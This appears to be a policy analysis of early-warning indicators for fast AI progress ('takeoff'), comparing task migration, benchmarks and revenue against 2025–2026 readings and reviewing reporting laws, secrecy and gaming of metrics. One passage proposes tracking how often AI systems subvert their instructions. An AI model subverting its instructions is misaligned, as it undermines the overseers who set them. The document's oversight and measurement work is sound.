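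FrontierMath had once been easier to forecast. In an earlier survey, described by Epoch AI, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Todd's forecast for a year later was lower. He explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so his forecasts often fell between the fast trend and the slow one. He also thought too little in multiples. On a steady exponential, going from 2% to 4% is as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

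Forecasting revenue more accurately doesn't make it a better guide to takeoff speed. Todd reports that, across a wider set of measures, events had moved only 70% to 90% as quickly as the very fast scenario in *AI 2027*. An analyst judging by revenue alone would have concluded that the world was ahead of the scenario, because in September Anthropic was earning about 1.7 times what the scenario projected for the leading company. Revenue is also uncertain even to people with access to a company's internal data. OpenAI could see its own contracts and daily usage, but its run rate at the end of November was still about 20% below what it had expected.

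## Comparing task migration, benchmarks and revenue as early warnings

If OpenAI can't forecast its own revenue accurately, outsiders are unlikely to date a takeoff precisely from any one series. They can still ask which indicator should move first and how often it would mislead them. The table scores task migration, benchmarks and revenue for each kind of takeoff. A good score on false alarms means the indicator gives few of them. The scores are judgements about the data available in late 2026, and better data could change them.

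| Criterion and takeoff | Task migration | Benchmarks | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time, capability | Poor (fair for AI research) | Good | Poor |
| Lead time, impact | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Causal link, capability | Poor (fair for AI research) | Good | Fair |
| Causal link, impact | Good | Fair | Fair |
| False alarms, capability | Fair | Fair | Poor |
| False alarms, impact | Fair | Poor | Fair |
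| Coverage, capability | Poor | Fair | Poor |
| Coverage, impact | Fair | Poor | Good |
| Resistance to manipulation, both | Poor | Fair | Good |
| Reporting delay, both | Fair | Good | Fair |

### Lead time and causal link

Benchmarks give the earliest warning of capability takeoff almost by definition, since ability comes before adoption and payment. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop about automated AI research, classes benchmarks as leading indicators for the same reason, and AI companies' usage records as trailing ones. Revenue has a somewhat better causal link to capability than task migration in ordinary firms does, because it helps pay for the chips that train the next model.

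AI research scores higher because of its feedback loop. *Four views of AI automation* argues that this loop makes the AI company the right unit to measure, rather than the model, the researcher or the economy, because a company can find its own bottlenecks and train models to relieve them.

The argument is plausible, but the timing so far only partly supports it. METR dates the faster progress at Anthropic from October 2025, and four months later Claude still led less than 1% of the company's research work. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration but thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic's task data therefore could not have provided early warning of this acceleration, though they might for the next one. A measure of tasks that Claude helped with but didn't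 lead might have risen sooner.

Task migration has the strongest causal link to impact takeoff. An insurer, for example, has to change who does the work before it can settle more claims with the same staff. A benchmark score shows only that this change may be possible, and revenue shows that someone is paying for AI but not what work it replaces.

All three score "fair" for their lead over economic effects, because nobody has measured these leads properly. Benchmarks probably have the longest but least regular lead. In the few dated cases, tasks moved to AI as much as a year before hiring or headcount changed. Customers start paying at about the time they start handing work to AI, so revenue should have a similar lead, except where falling prices hide it.

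### False alarms, coverage and delay

Faster task migration can be a false alarm about capability if firms are only catching up with models they have had for a year. Benchmarks can mislead when companies train their models for the tested subjects. Benchmark results also depend on the analysis. METR's estimates of the acceleration at Anthropic range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, as Lorica notes, and the figure is 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. Revenue is the most prone to false alarms because customers switch suppliers for reasons unrelated to how fast AI is improving.

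Benchmarks have the worst record of the three as early warnings of economic effects, because of results like those on GDPval. Task migration can mislead when the automated tasks are scattered, and revenue can mislead when firms pay for AI that doesn't change any of their employees' tasks.

The ranking of the three indicators by coverage almost reverses between a takeoff in the wider economy and one inside AI companies. Revenue covers paid AI use in every industry, which is what matters for economic effects, but neither revenue nor ordinary firms' task data cover the models that AI companies keep for themselves. Benchmarks could cover those models, but outsiders can rarely run the tests. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's public models alone could still be read as one unusual jump on an otherwise steady trend, and that adding the internal models rules this reading out. For economic effects,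 benchmarks contain no information about adoption. Task data contain some, but surveys of many firms collect little detail, and the more detailed usage logs cover few firms.

Revenue is the hardest measure to manipulate because auditors check it. Companies can train models to score well on a benchmark, but outsiders can repeat the test or write a new one. Most figures on task migration come from AI companies or from managers describing their own firms, and hardly anyone checks them.

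Benchmark results arrive soonest. The Census Bureau publishes AI use every two weeks but rarely asks about replaced tasks, AI companies publish their research figures when they choose, and booked revenue comes out quarterly. Benchmarks are this quick only for single results, though, and a change in the trend takes longer to recognise. In November 2026, for example, METR reported an acceleration that had begun 13 months earlier.

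### How to test whether one series leads another

The usual test starts by comparing one series with later values of another. Let *x* be the quarterly change in the share of tasks that AI does, and *y* the growth in output per worker. The analyst calculates

r(k) = correlation between x in quarter t and y in quarter t + k

for *k* = 0, 1, 2 and so on. If the correlation is highest at *k* = 2, task migration seems to lead output by two quarters. The series have to be changes or growth rates. Two series that rise every quarter are highly correlated at any lag, whether or not they have anything to do with each other.

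A high correlation might still be luck, so the analyst next tries to predict data that played no part in choosing the lag. That means estimating an equation such as

y(t+2) = a + b × y(t) + c × x(t)

on the early quarters and using it to forecast the later ones. The comparison is with the same equation without *x*. If the task data don't make the forecasts more accurate, they add nothing to what output's own history already shows. Economists call a version of this a Granger test. Even a series that passes it need not cause the other, because a new model could raise task migration at once and output two quarters later by some other route.

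Three years of quarterly data give 12 changes, and a four-quarter lead leaves eight pairs to compare. Eight pairs of unrelated numbers will show a correlation stronger than 0.7, positive or negative, about one time in twenty. An analyst who tries five lags has roughly a one in five chance of finding at least one such correlation. Holding back half of the data to test the forecast leaves even fewer pairs.

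Testing whether an indicator gives early warning of an acceleration requires accelerations to test it against, and monthly figures would provide more observations but no more accelerations. Epoch AI dates one acceleration in capabilities to early 2024, and METR dates another to October 2025. Neither was a takeoff, and two events are too few to establish how far in advance an indicator usually changes.

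The definitions have also changed too often. Since September 2025, the Census Bureau has changed its question, Anthropic has changed its labelling model and occupation codes, and METR has changed its set of tasks. Each revision can look like a change in speed, and most periods with comparable data last about a year or less.

Studying many firms is more promising than waiting for more data from one economy. If a thousand insurers automate the same task in different months, each one provides its own starting date. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) reports that Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, called for linking firms' survey answers to their actual hiring and wages at a Senate hearing in July.

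That could show how long changes in tasks normally precede changes in hiring, but the lead might not hold in a takeoff, when several new models could arrive within one hiring round. Toner and colleagues raise a more basic problem, which is that experts who expect AI research to speed up and experts who expect it to plateau start from different assumptions about how research works. Both groups may therefore find the same new data consistent with their view.

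### What the indicators showed in 2025 and 2026

The available readings can't replace a statistical test, but they do show what someone relying on each indicator would have believed at the time.

| Date | Indicator | Reading | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Task migration | Automated share of Claude chats up from 41% to 49% since January | Fell to 44% by February 2026 |
| September 2025 | Task migration (AI adoption) | AI use apparently falling at large US firms | Rose from about 30% to 40.7% between February and October 2026, with new wording |
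| February 2026 | Benchmarks | Models had matched experts on GDPval | In November, no model met Epoch's standard for an employee's work |
| March 2026 | Benchmarks | Longest time horizon about 12 hours, up from five | METR reported in November that progress had doubled in speed |
| Spring 2026 | Revenue | OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue growing at 8 times a year, up from 4.7 times in 2025 | Each grew by just under 50% in the third quarter, or roughly fivefold a year |
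| August 2026 | Task migration | Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research work, up from under 1% in February | Not yet known |

The two task measures from September 2025 gave opposite signals, and both were poor indicators. The automated share of chats even fell during the months when METR found capabilities advancing faster.

The March benchmark reading got the direction of change right but was very imprecise. The January forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gave only a one in five chance that the time horizon would be below about 15 hours at the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours within weeks, but the confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the real improvement on the previous model could have been tiny or enormous.

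*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, by Todd, is the best record of what a careful observer could infer in spring 2026. Todd examined benchmarks, revenue, researchers' productivity and the price of computing power, and concluded that it was too early to tell whether AI progress was accelerating. Anthropic's Mythos model seemed to make six months of progress in two on the company's own index, but was about on trend on Epoch's. Todd thought AI had probably made researchers around 1.6 times as productive, which would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast because research also needs chips. A lucky result or an unusually large training run seemed a more likely explanation for Mythos than AI speeding up research.

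Todd also said in advance what evidence to watch, including whether Anthropic's revenue would keep growing about tenfold a year or slow to OpenAI's rate. By the third quarter it had slowed to nearly that rate, which would have counted against an acceleration. But METR then found an acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it. This is only one case, but revenue was misleading in it, and people rarely specify a revenue test beforehand.

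The price of computing power gave a better signal. The cost of renting chips had historically fallen by around 30% a year, but it rose 30% in the four months before Todd wrote. A chip running capable AI workers becomes worth more, so its rent should rise towards the value of their work. But a chip shortage would also raise rents, so this indicator can at best supplement the other three.

The August 2026 reading makes it possible to set another test in advance. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly nears full automation by year-end. If the share that Claude doesn't lead keeps halving every 14 months, Claude would lead about 55% of the work by mid-2027 and about two thirds by December. The two paths differ little until the summer, but a reading of 90% in December would be strong evidence of acceleration, provided Anthropic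 hadn't changed the rating scale.

### A simple index

Firms could measure task migration far better than the published figures do. For example, an insurer could record how its adjusters divide their hours among four tasks before it starts using AI, and then track the share of each task that AI does.

| Task | Share of baseline hours | AI's share, first quarter | AI's share, next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
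| Examine claim forms | 40% | 90% | 95% |
| Review records | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Write letters | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Interview claimants | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| **Work moved to AI** | | **53%** | **65%** |

The first total is 0.4 × 90% + 0.3 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% + 0.1 × 0%, or 53%. By the next quarter, 65% of the work has moved. The work left to people has therefore fallen from 47% to 35%, and the time it would take to halve at that pace is

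Halving time = ln 2 / ln(47/35) = 2.35 quarters

This leaves out the time that adjusters spend directing and checking the AI. If this review takes 12% of baseline hours in both quarters, people's time falls from 59% to 47%, and the halving time becomes 3.05 quarters. If review had instead grown from 12% to 24%, people's time would have stayed at 59%, although AI had taken over another 12% of the work. The index should therefore report people's time without review, to show how much work has moved to AI, and with review, to show how much labour that has freed.

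Review also limits how far people's time can fall. If AI took over everything except the interviews, and review stayed at 12%, people's time could not fall below 22% of the baseline. The halving time would lengthen as people's time approached that floor, correctly indicating that the insurer will gain little more until it changes how it interviews or checks.

The hours have to be measured per claim, or a busy winter would look like a reversal of automation. The baseline list of tasks that AI could take over also has to stay fixed, so new tasks such as checking the AI's work are counted in people's time without being added to the list.

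If each quarter's total could be wrong by two percentage points, the true halving time, leaving out review, could be anywhere from 1.8 to 3.5 quarters. Two readings give only a speed, so to detect an acceleration the insurer needs at least a third, and the halving time must shrink by more than the error. Averaging over many insurers would reduce random errors, but not errors they all share, such as forgetting to count review.

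### Who could collect the data

Firms' project records already contain much of what the index needs. Claims software usually logs who completed each step, and automation project plans give the dates of the pilot and the switch to routine use. Review time is harder to measure because reading a letter leaves little trace, but adjusters could log their time for one week each quarter. For AI research, Chan and colleagues suggest that non-profits and other third parties develop the time-tracking software and design the surveys.

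Government surveys could ask a sample of firms for the same few numbers, which would show how much the insurers with the best records differ from the rest. At the July hearing, Carol Rogers of the Indiana Business Research Center asked Congress for standard definitions so that the answers would be comparable. A fixed definition of "AI did the task" would be more useful than another general question about AI use.

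Auditors could sample finished claims at random and check whether the AI did what the firm reported. AI companies will soon have suitable people, since the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Measuring research automation would be an extra duty for these auditors, but they would already be handling much of the relevant evidence.

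Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting by AI companies and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals. The main metrics they suggest are how a company divides its computing power, how much of its research spending goes on capital, how far it relies on AI in high-stakes decisions, and how often AI systems subvert their instructions. Toner and colleagues describe a similar two-tier system in which the government gets the sensitive details and the public gets a general report.

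Companies should report logs and samples of work as well as staff opinions. In its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey gave little evidence about the level of risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up.

### Reporting laws and OpenAI's call for mandatory tracking

No federal law requires firms or AI companies to report anything like this index. Several states now require notices about layoffs, which Giella (2026) describes in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*. A number of proposals are also before Congress.

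| Measure | What it would collect | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| New York layoff notices | Whether a mass layoff is related to AI | In use since 2025; no notice has cited AI |
| Connecticut's CART Act | Whether a mass layoff is connected to AI or other technology | In force since October 2026 |
| California's SB 951 | Notice of mass layoffs caused by AI; quarterly state summaries | Signed in September 2026; takes effect in July 2027 |
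| New York's AI Labor Information Act | AI's effects on private employers' staff and business practices | Awaiting the governor's signature in late August 2026 |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | AI-related layoffs at companies and federal agencies | Bills in the Senate and House |
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | New survey questions, voluntary company data and layoff disclosures | Senate bill; hearing in July 2026 |
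| Senate AI transparency bill | Disclosures by certain AI companies | Announced in September 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | Tests by government evaluators working inside AI companies | Discussion draft, December 2026 |

Layoff notices are the least useful of these for early warning. They come after the tasks have moved to AI, and they miss the more common case, where an employer leaves a vacancy unfilled. Employers attributed no layoffs to AI in New York's notices, in a period when employers nationally blamed it for well over 100,000 job cuts. This suggests that adding a box to the form isn't enough to get honest answers.

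The New York bill is closer to what is needed because it covers AI's effects on work beyond layoffs. The New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026) gives its sponsors' case. The PREPARE Act is also closer. Roll Call reports that it would have the Labor Department develop benchmarks for which tasks AI may automate and track how workers move between affected jobs. Its main weakness is that sharing adoption data would be voluntary for companies.

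The Federal Trade Commission would enforce the transparency bill, which *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reported first. The SAFE AI Act, which goes furthest, would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models, make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and keep a set level of human oversight. These requirements would be hard to enforce without agreed ways to measure capability growth and oversight. But Hashim and colleagues note that most of the act's provisions would take effect only after 18 months, and in Davidson's simulations a fast takeoff could be over by then. The MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act would also create a federal testing regime, and none of the three acts has become law.

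OpenAI wrote in September that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track our progress" towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI (OpenAI). Under the plan in OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published in June, companies would publish progress reports, with redactions for security and trade secrets, and share measurements with CAISI. Assessors certified by CAISI would regularly check those measurements using methods that CAISI develops. Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) repeated the call for shared measures and urged Congress to act before it adjourned.

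OpenAI's critics doubt that its lobbying matches its statements. The New York legislator Alex Bores, quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, says the company has supported the independent audits in the Massachusetts legislation. Under the June plan, the federal framework would also override state laws on the same risks, which would suit a company facing many different state rules. These concerns are a reason for someone other than the companies to write the definitions, though they don't weaken the case for the measurements.

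### Secrecy, privacy and gaming

Anthropic's estimates from August show how much secrecy can hide. The company told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic privately put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public learned of METR's doubts in November.

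Companies have a legitimate reason for secrecy, since details of how they automate research could help rivals do the same. Publishing only industry totals protects them less than it seems to, because if three companies report and the government publishes their average, each can use its own figure to work out the average of the other two. A broad band, such as a halving time between 12 and 18 months, would reveal less. Delaying publication would also protect secrets, but a six-month delay would take up more than half of a takeoff lasting 0.8 years, so the government should get the figures immediately even if the public gets them later.

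Strict rules could also make companies less forthcoming. At a workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, some participants with government experience said that AI companies already share information informally, and a legal duty could give lawyers more say over what they pass on. A fixed list of required figures might also soon be out of date. But voluntary reporting leaves each company free to stop when the numbers become awkward, which is when they matter most. A short list of compulsory measures, with informal talks for everything else, seems the better compromise.

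Privacy is the harder problem in ordinary firms. Logs detailed enough to measure review time also show how each adjuster spends the day. A firm could calculate its four task shares internally and send the government only the totals, with no figures for small teams. Employees who expect to lose their jobs because of the index will still understate how much AI does.

People will also be tempted to skew any published measure, up or down depending on the consequences of a high figure. A chief executive who has promised investors an AI transformation will want a high figure, and can get one by counting AI drafts as automated work even when adjusters rewrite them. An AI company facing a limit on how fast its capabilities may grow will want a low one, and could classify an agent's work as assistance because a researcher clicked "approve".

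The best protection against misreporting is to require figures that are hard to falsify together. Chan and colleagues propose combining their metrics because no single one tracks automation perfectly. An AI company that understated its agents' share of research would still have to explain how it had used its computing power, and an insurer that exaggerated its automation would have to explain why its adjusters still spent as many hours on each claim.
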